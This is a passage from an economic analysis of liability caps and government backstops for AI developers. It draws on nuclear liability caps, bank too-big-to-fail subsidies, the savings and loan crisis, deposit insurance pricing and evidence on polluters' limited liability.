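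According to Heyes and Liston-Heyes, a vice-president of New Brunswick Power said in 1994 that the cap had been a prerequisite for building the Point Lepreau plant and would influence decisions about future plants. His company was defending the cap at the time, so he had a reason to stress its importance. An insurers' representative told the same 1997 committee that the world market could supply C$800 million or more in coverage, over ten times the limit, so a shortage of insurance did not force Canada to set the cap where it did.

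No higher court reviewed Wright's findings. The plaintiffs gave up after ten years because, Rubin wrote, they could not have paid the other side's legal costs if they had lost again. In later testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness who had followed the litigation predicted that judges would strike the cap down after a real accident. A cap is worth less if investors share that view. If they think it has an even chance of being upheld after an accident, they will value it at about half of what the formulas give.

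### Which conditions carry over to AI

Winter's basic reasoning applies to AI developers as well as to utilities. They have discretion over safety, they notice what it costs, and under a low cap they would pay a few cents on the dollar for the worst outcomes. Winter could not say how much the risk rises, and the increase is probably even harder to estimate for AI. Engineers can trace how a reactor fails component by component, and the design stays much the same for decades. Even so, expert estimates of the chance of the most severe accident at one type of Canadian reactor differed by a factor of 13. AI developers release new models every few months, and some of the danger comes from people trying to cause harm.

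The nuclear industry's two restraints, the operator's own losses and regulation, are weaker for AI. A meltdown destroys the reactor, but a cyberattack carried out with a developer's model could leave the model and the data centers intact. The developer would then lose only customers and staff, who might come back. A government could rely on regulation, as Canada did, only if it had similar power to license models and put inspectors inside the companies.

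Nuclear law also concentrates liability on the operator and releases its suppliers, which made the Ontario appeal judges uneasy. An AI law that did the same might make the developer solely liable and release the businesses that deploy its models. Victims would know whom to sue, but a bank or hospital would have less reason to be careful about how much access to its systems it gave an AI agent.

The last difference arises after a disaster begins. Heyes and Liston-Heyes note that once damage passes the cap, further damage costs the operator nothing, so it has too little reason to stop an accident from getting worse. A reactor operator's staff have another reason to contain the accident, because they are on site and in danger themselves. An AI disaster might unfold over weeks, while the developer decides each day whether to withdraw a model that is still earning money. If the model brings in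 $50 million a day and the damage has passed the cap, withdrawing it a day sooner costs the developer $50 million and saves it nothing in liability, however much harm the model would do that day.

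## What too-big-to-fail guarantees did for large banks

There is better evidence of what public protection is worth to large banks than to reactor owners, because investors trade bank debt every day. Before 2008, many investors believed that governments would rescue any bank that was "too big to fail", meaning that its collapse might bring down the economy. No law guaranteed this, but the belief alone made borrowing cheaper for these banks.

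### How an expected rescue lowers interest

A lender charges a risky borrower more than a safe one, to make up for the money it expects to lose. In its *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2014) wrote this extra charge, the credit spread, as

spread = *q* · [*p* · *S* + (1 − *p*) · *L*].

Here *q* is the yearly chance that the bank gets into distress, and *p* is the chance that the government then rescues it. Lenders lose a share *S* of their money with a rescue and a larger share *L* without one. The expected rescue therefore saves the bank *q* · *p* · (*L* − *S*) a year on each dollar it borrows. This saving is the yearly price of Merton's put option, which the government gives the bank for free.

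Suppose lenders to a distressed bank would lose 60 percent without a rescue and nothing with one. If the chance of distress is 0.5 percent and the chance of rescue is 50 percent, the bank pays 15 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for expected losses instead of 30. In a crisis, the chance of distress might rise to 4 percent and the chance of rescue to 90 percent. The bank then pays 24 basis points instead of 240. The saving grows from 15 basis points to 216, mostly because distress is more likely.

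The guarantee also reduces the extra interest the bank pays when it takes more risk. If the bank doubles its chance of distress from 0.5 to 1 percent, its spread rises by 15 basis points, compared with 30 without the expected rescue. Lenders therefore have less reason to monitor the bank, and the bank has less reason to avoid risks they would object to.

### Three ways to measure the advantage

The simplest way to estimate the subsidy is to compare the interest that large and small banks pay on their bonds. The IMF considered this comparison misleading because large banks borrow for longer and have more debt relative to their assets, and both raise the interest they pay. It found that large American banks paid more than others for most of the decade to 2013, which led some in the industry to conclude that no subsidy existed. When the IMF compared large banks only with banks that had similar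 debt levels, the large banks paid less.

Moral hazard can also hide the advantage. In the example above, a protected bank with a 1 percent chance of distress pays 30 basis points, the same as an unprotected bank with half the risk would pay. A researcher who compared the two would find no subsidy, although the protected bank would pay 60 basis points if nobody expected a rescue.

The IMF relied more on two other methods. One uses credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. A bank's share price reflects its chance of failure but not the chance of a rescue for its lenders, provided shareholders lose everything in a failure. The IMF therefore used share prices to calculate what a swap should cost if no rescue were expected, and treated the gap between that and the actual price as the subsidy. The other method uses ratings from Fitch, which grades a bank both with and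 without expected support. The IMF converted the difference between the two grades into interest using the historical relation between ratings and bond yields.

| Large banks in 2013 | Advantage from swap prices | Advantage from credit ratings |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 basis points | 15 basis points |
| United Kingdom | 60 basis points | 20 basis points |
| Japan | 60 basis points | 25 basis points |
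| Euro area | 90 basis points | 60 basis points |

The IMF estimated the subsidy to the most globally important banks in 2011–12 at $15 billion to $70 billion in the United States and $90 billion to $300 billion in the euro area. The ranges are wide because swap prices react quickly to market panics, while rating agencies revise their ratings slowly.

The best sign that these figures measure expected rescues is how they moved in 2008. The measured subsidy to American investment banks rose after the government helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing Bear Stearns in March. In September the government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and within a month the subsidy had fallen to zero. It recovered after the surviving investment banks came under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

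### Why the advantage seemed to vanish

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reached a less certain answer three months after the IMF. GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) returned to bond yields but adjusted them for each bank's risk and how easily investors could sell its bonds. Because there is no agreed way to measure either, GAO ran 42 versions of its model for every year from 2006 to 2013. Each version compared a bank with $1 trillion of assets to an otherwise similar bank with $10 billion.

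In 2008, the larger bank borrowed more cheaply in all 42 versions of GAO's model, by 17 to 630 basis points. By 2013, it paid more in 30 of the 42 versions, and the results ranged from 196 basis points less to 63 more. The 2013 results depended heavily on how GAO measured size. The larger bank paid 23 to 59 basis points more in versions that used total assets, but at least 161 less in versions that used only whether a bank had more than $50 billion in assets.

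The Treasury read the study as a sign that the post-crisis Dodd-Frank Act had ended too big to fail as a matter of law. GAO was more cautious, because it had also examined what would have happened in 2013 if banks had been as risky as in 2008. In most versions of that analysis, large banks had an advantage again. The IMF had found something similar using ratings, which implied that expected support was worth 75 basis points to a distressed American bank, five times the average for large American banks. The advantage had shrunk partly because banks were healthier, so it could return if they weakened.

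Governments had meanwhile tried to make rescues unnecessary. They required large banks to hold more capital and to issue debt that officials can write off or turn into shares if a bank fails, so that lenders pay before taxpayers do. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined the results. The consultation version of its *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) found that large banks' funding advantage had fallen after 2012 but was still at least as large as before the crisis. The pre-crisis advantage was a low baseline, because investors at that time underestimated how likely banks were to fail.

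An addendum to the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2021) estimated the subsidy from the returns that shareholders require. On that measure, the subsidy peaked at 3 to 7 percent a year in February 2009. During the pandemic, it rose from a low level by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points between March and August 2020. Governments were supporting the whole economy, so the rise may partly reflect a belief that no large company would be allowed to fail. The Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that moral hazard had decreased but that gaps in the reforms remained.

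Later studies still disagree about whether large banks had a funding advantage. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, found that the largest American banks paid roughly 170 percent more for wholesale debt after the crisis than before it, at the same risk of insolvency, which implies a large subsidy beforehand. Bednarek and Roling (2021), in *Analysing funding costs advantages using European primary market bond yield spreads*, examined almost 75,000 bonds from 28 European countries and found no evidence that important banks had ever had such an advantage. However, many of the bonds in their comparison group came from Germany, where formal state guarantees for public banks until 2005 could have hidden an advantage in the early years.

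CORE Econ's *Too big to fail* describes 106 estimates of large banks' funding advantage from 19 studies, ranging from about zero to 3.5 percentage points. The estimated advantage was largest, on average, during the 2007–2009 crisis, so a figure from calm years is a poor guide to what a guarantee is worth in a crisis.

### Whether protected banks took more risk

Cheaper borrowing doesn't prove that a bank became reckless. Comparing the risks of large and small banks is also a weak test, because the two groups differ in many other ways. The results of these comparisons conflict. The IMF cites one study in which larger American banks took more risk and another in which large British banks took no more risk than small ones.

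Germany came closer to an experiment when it ended public guarantees for its savings banks. Towns and districts own most of these banks and used to guarantee their debts without limit. After private banks complained of unfair competition, the European Commission and the German government agreed in July 2001 to end the guarantees by July 2005. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, compared the savings banks before and after the decision. They used German banks that had never had the guarantee as a control group, to separate the effect of the guarantee from the effect of the economy.

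Unlike the control group, the savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers. They also moved away from the kinds of funding whose cost depends most on a bank's risk. The interest on their bonds rose right after the announcement, while the control group's stayed the same. This is good evidence of moral hazard because the Commission and the German government removed the protection, not the banks themselves. The full effect may be larger, since the savings banks kept a mutual scheme that supports members in trouble.

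In an earlier study, *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011) used ratings to identify protected banks across the developed world. They found no evidence that protection made banks take more risk, except at state-owned banks. But the competitors of protected banks took much more risk. A bank with cheap funding earns a comfortable margin, which it would lose by failing, while its rivals have thinner margins and less to lose.

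The two findings are compatible, since German savings banks are publicly owned. But the second is a reason not to apply the first directly to privately owned AI developers. It also suggests that if a backstop covered only the leading developers, smaller rivals without it might take less care in order to keep up, a danger the care model leaves out.

Protection can also affect how much business banks do. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note based on an early version of the study by Berndt and colleagues, credits subsidized funding with helping the largest banks grow rapidly before the crisis, but finds that it no longer does.

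### Lenders and shareholders

The bank guarantee mainly protected lenders. When JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns, the lenders were safe but the shareholders lost almost everything. Governments partly rescued some shareholders, as when Britain supported Royal Bank of Scotland. This is one reason the IMF's swap method may understate the subsidy. A liability cap would protect shareholders by design, because it reduces what the company owes.

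In the care model, the developer with $400 billion of assets got $50 billion of that from lenders. In the trillion-dollar disaster, a bank-style guarantee would repay the lenders, but victims would still take everything the developer owned. Shareholders would lose $350 billion, so they would want to prevent the disaster. The table assumes that lenders without a guarantee can see how careful the developer is and charge accordingly.

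| Protection | Loss the developer's investors bear | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 billion | 0.125% |
| Guarantee for $50 billion of debt | $350 billion | 0.14% |
| Guarantee for $380 billion of debt | $20 billion | 2.5% |
| $15 billion liability cap | $15 billion | 3.3% |

Guaranteeing a company's debt barely changes its incentives if shareholders provide most of its funding, but is dangerous if the company is funded like a bank, as in the third row, because its shareholders have so little at stake. A $15 billion cap gives even a company with little debt about the same incentives as a heavily indebted bank with guaranteed lenders. Evidence from banks therefore probably understates the effect of a low cap on a rich developer, at least where investors respond to possible losses as the model assumes.

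OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money by selling shares. OpenAI's March 2025 funding round was worth up to $40 billion. Data centers rely more on debt, and often a different company owes it. In October 2025, Meta arranged about $27 billion of debt for a site in Louisiana through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. If a developer rents its computers from such a venture, people harmed by the developer's model would normally have no claim on the buildings. The lenders would lose money only if the developer stopped paying rent.

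### The "backstop" OpenAI disowned

People argued publicly about this kind of debt in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps government would help pay for its chips and data centers. She mentioned a federal "backstop" and said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let the company borrow more against the same equipment. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, far more than its revenue.

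Her description closely matches the bank mechanism. A lender with a federal guarantee does not have to worry about how fast the chips lose value, and when a company borrows more to buy the same equipment, its shareholders bear a smaller share of the loss.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, answered the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier developers, so others would replace any that failed. Friar said that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, and that it should be allowed to fail.

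Sacks used one of the tests that regulators apply to banks: whether anyone else can provide the same service. His answer works for one badly run company, but less well if a collapse in AI investment hits all five companies at once. The IMF notes that governments have rescued groups of smaller banks because there were "too many to fail."

The dispute was only about loans, and a promise to repay OpenAI's lenders would not have compensated people harmed by its models. Altman had earlier told the economist Tyler Cowen that government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He later explained that he had meant catastrophes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, rather than loans. He added that he did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies.

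## Flat-rate deposit insurance and the savings and loan crisis

Deposit insurance is a written promise, whereas investors in large banks could only guess that the government would rescue them. Until 1993, American institutions paid a flat-rate premium for this insurance, so a reckless lender paid the same per dollar of deposits as a careful one. Under that system, more than a thousand savings and loan associations, or thrifts, failed between 1986 and 1995, mostly at taxpayers' expense.

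### How the thrifts became insolvent

Thrifts took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate home mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay more for deposits while their old mortgages kept earning the old rates. In an example from *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a $100,000 mortgage paying 8 percent might have been worth only $80,000 by then, but the thrift still owed its depositors $100,000.

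The thrift industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets were insolvent. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, a separate government insurer that covered thrift deposits, had $6.3 billion in reserve. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion.

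Deposit insurance kept savers from withdrawing their money, and a thrift that wanted more deposits only had to offer a slightly higher rate.

The government then made it easier for thrifts to grow. In 1980 Congress raised the insured limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 allowed thrifts to lend property developers the full appraised value of a project, and California, Florida and Texas gave their state-chartered thrifts more freedom still. The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, cut its net worth requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent and relaxed its accounting rules. Officials hoped interest rates would fall and the thrifts would recover, and the Reagan administration opposed spending public money to close them.

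Between 1982 and 1985, thrift assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice as fast as bank assets. Under the new rules, a thrift's founders could put in $2 million and have $1.3 billion of assets within a year. Empire Savings, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million of assets to more than $300 million in two years, paying about one percentage point more than banks on large deposits. It failed in March 1984.

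### A bet with the insurer's money

A hypothetical thrift has $100 million of deposits and $95 million of assets, so its net worth is −$5 million. Its owners can invest in a property venture that has a 20 percent chance of gaining $15 million and an 80 percent chance of losing $10 million. On average, the venture loses $5 million.

If the owners turn down the venture and the regulator closes the thrift, they get nothing and the insurer pays $5 million. If they accept and win, the thrift is worth $10 million, all of which belongs to them. If they lose, they still get nothing, but the insurer pays $15 million. The owners hold the same put option as a judgment-proof developer, so the venture is worth $2 million to them even though it raises the insurer's expected loss from $5 million to $12 million.

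The table shows the same venture for thrifts with different net worth.

| Net worth now | Owners' average stake after the bet | Insurer's expected loss without the bet | Insurer's expected loss with the bet | Do the owners bet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$5 million | $2 million | $5 million | $12 million | Yes |
| $3 million | $3.6 million | Nothing | $5.6 million | Yes |
| $5 million | $4 million | Nothing | $4 million | No |
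| $15 million | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The thrift with $3 million is solvent but still gambles, because it has so little to lose. With these invented odds, a thrift takes the bet if it has less than $3.75 million. One that just met the old 5 percent requirement would therefore refuse, while one that just met the new 3 percent requirement would accept.

Suppose that the insurer anticipates the bet and charges a fee equal to the loss it would add. The thrift with $3 million would owe $5.6 million. Its owners would refuse the bet because it would leave them with an average of $2.5 million, less than they have now. The insolvent thrift would owe $7 million, but it would pay with money that it owes to depositors. Its owners would still bet, because they would keep $3 million if the venture succeeded and lose nothing if it failed. A risk-based fee can restrain a weak firm, but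 an insolvent one has to be closed or tightly controlled.

### The bill

*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000), by FDIC economists Curry and Shibut, counts 1,043 failed thrifts with $519 billion of assets from 1986 to 1995. The total cost was $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion, or 81 percent, and the industry paid $29.1 billion. Some published estimates are two or three times as high because they add decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut leave that interest out, just as the price of a house doesn't include mortgage interest.

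Forecasters underestimated the cost of closing failed thrifts. In the year before Congress funded the cleanup in August 1989, most estimates for the thrifts still to be closed were between $30 billion and $50 billion. By June 1991, the official range was $100 billion to $160 billion. The thrifts' accounts were out of date and examiners had visited too rarely, so the government did not know how much it had already lost.

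### How much each cause contributed

The flat premium can't explain the timing of the collapse. Thrifts had been covered by deposit insurance since the 1930s, yet only 143 failed in the 45 years before 1980, at a cost of $306 million.

Higher interest rates caused the first losses. Closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost $25 billion, about a sixth of the final bill. If that shortfall had grown at 10 percent a year for seven years, it would have reached $49 billion, or about a third of the bill. Higher rates probably caused less than a third, because rates fell sharply in 1983 and many ordinary thrifts became profitable again.

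Delay seems to have done more damage. The best evidence comes from mutual savings banks, which, like the thrifts, held long mortgages and paid a flat premium, but were insured by the FDIC. The FDIC had enough money to close the failing ones, and it kept the others from growing quickly. Some later failed, but the FDIC reports that they cost far less than the thrifts did. The comparison is imperfect, because savings banks were a smaller industry, few of them were in Texas, and the FDIC was assessing its own performance. Still, it shows that a flat premium and a large interest-rate loss did not have to end in disaster.

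The thrifts' regulator lacked staff as well as money. In 1984 its examiners earned an average of $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and the industry often hired away the experienced examiners. When the regulator moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, examinations in the district fell by a third, just as Texas thrifts were growing fastest.

Some of the later losses were bad luck, and careful lenders in Texas lost money too. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, Congress removed tax breaks for property the same year, and by the end of 1987 house prices in Houston were more than 30 percent below their 1984 level.

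Fraud is the hardest cause to measure. According to the FDIC's history, most thrifts were not fraudulent, and high-risk development loans were probably the main cause of failures after 1982. The history gives no figure for fraud's share. Fraud and gambling overlapped. On a $1 million project, a thrift could lend the developer $1.28 million, take back the extra $280,000 as fees and two years' interest, and report healthy income. Its owners could then pay themselves dividends and salaries before anyone knew whether the project would succeed. Owners who do this profit even if the project fails, so they have less reason to care about the odds than the owners in the earlier example.

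These causes compounded each other, so the cost of the crisis can't be divided exactly among them. The national commission concluded in 1993 that deposit insurance was a necessary condition for the collapse, since it kept money flowing to thrifts that savers would otherwise have left. That criticism applies to insuring insolvent firms, whatever the premium. The flat premium probably mattered most for thrifts that were weak but still solvent, like the one with $3 million in the table.

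### The restraint of a valuable franchise

Deposit insurance worked well for fifty years, even if it always rewarded risk. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that limits on competition had discouraged banks from taking risks by making their charters valuable. If a bank failed, its owners would lose years of comfortable profits. As competition grew, he argued, charters lost value and banks took more risk. Keeley's 1988 working paper tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986.

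Economists call a bank's expected future profits its franchise value. Suppose the thrift in the example with $3 million of net worth also expects future profits worth $1 million, which it would lose if it failed. It then has $4 million at stake, and the bet would leave it with an average of $3.8 million, so it refuses. Even the insolvent thrift might refuse if its expected future profits were large enough. If they were worth $12 million and the regulator gave it time to earn them, it could cover its $5 million shortfall and leave its owners $7 million, while betting would give them only $4.4 million on average.

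The Texas property crash allowed a more direct test. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, reasoned that if a shock wiped out current profits, thrifts with good prospects would play safe until they recovered, and the rest would gamble. One of her two measures of risk was brokered deposits, large sums that brokers move to whichever institution pays most. Between 1984 and 1987, brokered deposits' average share of assets at Texas thrifts rose from 4.0 to 7.7 percent, while it fell slightly in the rest of the country. The gap between the riskiest and safest tenth of Texas thrifts roughly doubled.

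In cities, where the crash hit, thrifts with a lower franchise value were more likely to increase their risk. Rural thrifts showed no such pattern, which fits the theory because overbuilding was mainly an urban problem. Risk was measured by direct investment in property and by brokered deposits, and the result was weaker for brokered deposits. For direct investment, the result reversed among thrifts with more than $1 billion of assets, mainly because of the large ones that failed. Gan describes earlier studies as mixed, although Keeley's supported the theory.

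Franchise value is therefore a reason not to assume that every guarantee encourages firms to gamble. But it is an unreliable safeguard, because a competitor or a fall in prices can destroy it within a few years while the guarantee stays in force.

### Deposit insurance in other countries

The savings and loan crisis involved one industry in one decade, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely. The effect was larger where governments had freed bank interest rates, where legal and regulatory institutions were weak, and where the insurance covered more.

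A country may adopt deposit insurance because it fears a crisis, which would make insurance look harmful even if it were not. The researchers tried to correct for this by using adoption in neighboring countries, which is less likely to depend on the health of a country's own banks. *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline* (Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt, 2024) reports that the estimates imply a country with an insured limit of four times its income per person is five times as likely to have a crisis as one with a limit below its income per person.

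Later research is more mixed. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt's review includes a study they co-wrote, which found that generous insurance made banks riskier in ordinary years but safer during the global financial crisis, and that the harm outweighed the benefit over the whole period. Other studies they review found no increase in risk-taking. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn’t the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) reported that data from two sociologists, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, suggested that a larger government backstop reduced dangerous behavior by banks.

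Part of the disagreement arises because deposit insurance prevents some of the bank failures it covers, a benefit that an AI backstop would mostly lack. Depositors who fear that others will withdraw their money have reason to withdraw their own first, and the rush can ruin a sound bank. Insurance removes the reason to rush. A promise to pay the victims of a cyberattack can't prevent the attack, so the benefit that offsets moral hazard in banking doesn't carry over, and an AI backstop has to be justified by what it does for victims or for investment.

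### Charging for risk after 1991

A 1991 law required the FDIC to base premiums on risk and introduced "prompt corrective action", a set of restrictions that tighten as a bank's capital falls. These restrictions addressed the delay that had made the thrift crisis so expensive.

The new premiums began in 1993. The FDIC sorted institutions into nine groups by capital and examiners' ratings. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) compares what the groups paid with how often their members failed within five years. Three of the nine groups show the pattern. Premiums are in cents a year per $100 of deposits, and the failure rates cover banks classified from 1985 to 2000, with the new groups also applied to the years before 1993.

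| Condition of the bank | Premium in 1993 | Premium from late 1996 to 2006 | Premium in 2007–08 | Failed within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized, healthy | 23 | 0 | 5 to 7 | 0.8% |
| Adequately capitalized, some concern | 29 | 10 | 10 | 5.5% |
| Less than adequately capitalized, serious concern | 31 | 27 | 43 | 28.8% |

The risk groups predicted failure well, but premiums varied little between them. In 1993 the weakest banks paid about a third more than the strongest, although banks in that condition failed 37 times as often. The FDIC kept the range narrow because it feared that a premium fully reflecting a weak bank's risk would push the bank into failure. Then, for about ten years, the law barred the FDIC from charging well-run banks once the insurance fund was large enough, and more than 95 percent of institutions paid nothing. By 2005, over 1,100 new banks with $262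 billion of deposits had never paid a premium. Congress lifted the restriction in 2006.

Banks seem to have responded where premiums did vary. Shoukry (2023), in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, studied a period when premiums changed for some American banks before others. The differences in premiums gave banks a strong incentive to limit their risk, but also encouraged them to exploit gaps between the rules. *Can Risk-Based Deposit Insurance Premiums Control Moral Hazard?* (2002) argues that premiums can't control moral hazard alone, and that the insurer also needs examinations and payments that depend on outcomes. The worked example supports this, since no fee below $10 million would have stopped the insolvent thrift.

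Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term, fixed-rate bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, much as the thrifts' mortgages had. Most of its customers were businesses with deposits above the insured limit of $250,000. When they rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, the bank failed within two days. The government then covered all deposits in full, including amounts above the limit.

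An AI backstop with a risk-based fee would face the same difficulties with less information. The FDIC had data from decades of bank failures, and it still charged the riskiest banks too little. A fee based on each developer's own risk would also not account for the chance that several developers fail together, for example because they all rely on the same flawed safety method. Bank premiums have this fault too, which can encourage banks to take the same risks as one another.

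### Which AI developers have nothing left to lose

The worst gambling came from insolvent thrifts, whose owners had nothing left to lose. The leading AI developers are in nearly the opposite position. OpenAI ran at a loss in 2024, but a loss doesn't make a company insolvent if investors expect large profits later. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars because of those expectations has an enormous franchise value, which a disaster would put at risk.

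The closer match is a developer that has little cash and can't raise more, or one that borrowed heavily to buy chips that have since lost most of their value. Another is a developer that has already caused more damage than it could ever pay for, since further harm costs it nothing.

Even these companies lack the thrifts' access to insured deposits. An insolvent thrift could keep growing because insured savers didn't care whether it survived, but a failing developer has to find investors or lenders who would lose their own money. A liability cap doesn't change that, because it doesn't promise to repay anyone if the company simply runs out of cash. A federal loan guarantee would protect lenders from that loss. This is the kind of backstop that OpenAI disowned in November 2025, and it is the one most likely to repeat the thrift crisis if the government kept extending it to an already insolvent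 developer.

Falling behind in a race can have a similar effect to insolvency. Suppose that rushing out a model would bring a developer $10 billion in extra customers and investment, but with a 5 percent chance of the trillion-dollar disaster. A developer with $400 billion to lose has an expected loss of $20 billion, so it waits. A developer with $20 billion to lose has an expected loss of only $1 billion, so it rushes, even though it is solvent and the expected damage to everyone is $50 billion. A developer that has fallen behind may also have more to gain from rushing. If it would lose most of its customers by waiting, rushing might be worth $30 billion, and then even a developer with $400 billion to lose would rush.

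A fee or a fine can still deter a solvent laggard, as the fee deterred the thrift with $3 million, because the laggard has something left to lose. The deterrent effect depends on everything its owners could lose, and its place in the race is only a rough guide to that. A lagging laboratory inside Alphabet or Microsoft puts the parent's assets at risk too, unless the parent has moved it into a subsidiary that owns very little. Gan's results also suggest that a setback won't affect every developer the same way. One with promising research may become more careful, so that it survives long enough to profit from that research.

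A $15 billion liability cap would give the developer with $400 billion almost the same incentives as the laggard. If the disaster cost it nothing beyond the capped liability, it would expect to lose only $750 million by rushing for the $10 billion gain.

Desperate firms can also change how healthy ones behave. Insolvent Texas thrifts bid so high for deposits that sound banks in the state had to pay about half a percentage point more in interest. Banks also copied the thrifts' lax lending terms to keep their customers. Hugh McColl, who ran the bank NCNB, said that a neighbor's poor lending policy could "crush even your wisest decision." A failing AI developer that skipped its safety tests could put similar pressure on its rivals to release early.

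Regulators could compare a thrift's assets with its deposits to tell when to close it, though they often failed to act. No equivalent test exists for an AI developer, whose value rests mainly on expectations that can collapse within a week. A backstop law could create one by requiring each developer to hold enough cash or insurance to pay its retention (the share of losses it must cover itself), and to stop training new models if it falls short.

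## Whether developers' safety decisions respond to liability

A liability cap can make a developer reckless only if its safety decisions depend on what it might have to pay. Nobody has measured this for AI, but economists have studied other industries where a change in the law exposed some companies or doctors to lawsuits and protected others.

### Polluters with protected parents

The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even after a site has closed. The average cleanup costs $43 million and some cost far more, so a small subsidiary may go bankrupt before paying. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts let the government collect from the parent company if the parent had been able to control the subsidiary, while others required proof that the parent had itself run the subsidiary's plant. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court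 adopted the second, narrower rule nationwide.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. Using data on the plants of 6,953 parent companies, they compared plants in regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where the narrower rule already applied. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to production, such as modifying equipment, by 15 to 17 percent. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the plants were taking less care, not producing more.

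The increase came mainly from the subsidiaries least able to pay, where a parent's protection is worth most. It also came from companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile, as holders of stock options do. Both patterns fit moral hazard, and they make this the best evidence critics of a backstop have from outside banking.

The effect in the pollution study is much smaller than the 27-fold increase in the care model, but the change in liability was probably smaller too. In that model, risk would rise 5 to 9 percent if the amount a company stands to lose fell by only 5 to 8 percent. The *Bestfoods* ruling may not have reduced the average parent company's exposure by much more than that, because it made no difference when the subsidiary stayed solvent. A $15 billion cap would remove 96 percent of the exposure of a developer with $400 billion. The pollution study therefore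 supports the critics' claim about the direction of the effect, but it can't show how far care would fall after so large a change.

### Moving the hazard into a small firm

A rich company can also avoid liability by having a poor one do the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied risks such as cancer from workplace chemicals, where the disease appears many years after exposure and the damages are very large. A company that expects such claims can buy the hazardous component from a small supplier, which may have closed by the time the workers fall ill.

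Ringleb and Wiggins examined how many small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, when the law on such diseases became stricter. They linked the stricter law to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky sectors. This is weaker evidence than the pollution study, because stricter liability can also attract small firms through ordinary competition, even if no large company hands over its work.

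*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes a case that shows how the method works. In 1973 Allied Chemical hired Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees, to make the pesticide Kepone. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

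Alberini and Austin also tested whether strict liability makes companies safer. Twenty-seven states held polluters strictly liable under their own cleanup laws by 1987, and 40 did by 1995. Their first comparison of states showed no benefit, but states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, which made the rule look worse than it was. Once they allowed for this, they found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills. They also found signs that risky work had moved to smaller firms, though another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* cautions that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

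A rich AI developer's exposure without a cap may therefore be smaller than its assets suggest. If a developer with $400 billion put its riskiest models in a subsidiary with $5 billion, and courts did not hold the parent liable, the parent would have less at stake than under a $15 billion cap that it had to insure in full, so the backstop would increase care. Separating a frontier model this way is harder than separating a pesticide, because the subsidiary would need the parent's researchers, data centers and customers, and each shared resource gives victims an argument for suing the parent.

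### Doctors whom some patients can't sue

Liability can change what people do without making anyone safer. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the US Military Health System, in which active-duty patients treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue for malpractice. Retirees and family members treated on base can sue, as can anyone the system sends to a civilian hospital. The researchers used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 (NBER, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, 2018). They compared active-duty patients on and off base, and used patients who could sue in either place to account for other differences between the hospitals. They also tracked what happened when base hospitals closed and many service members moved to hospitals they could sue.

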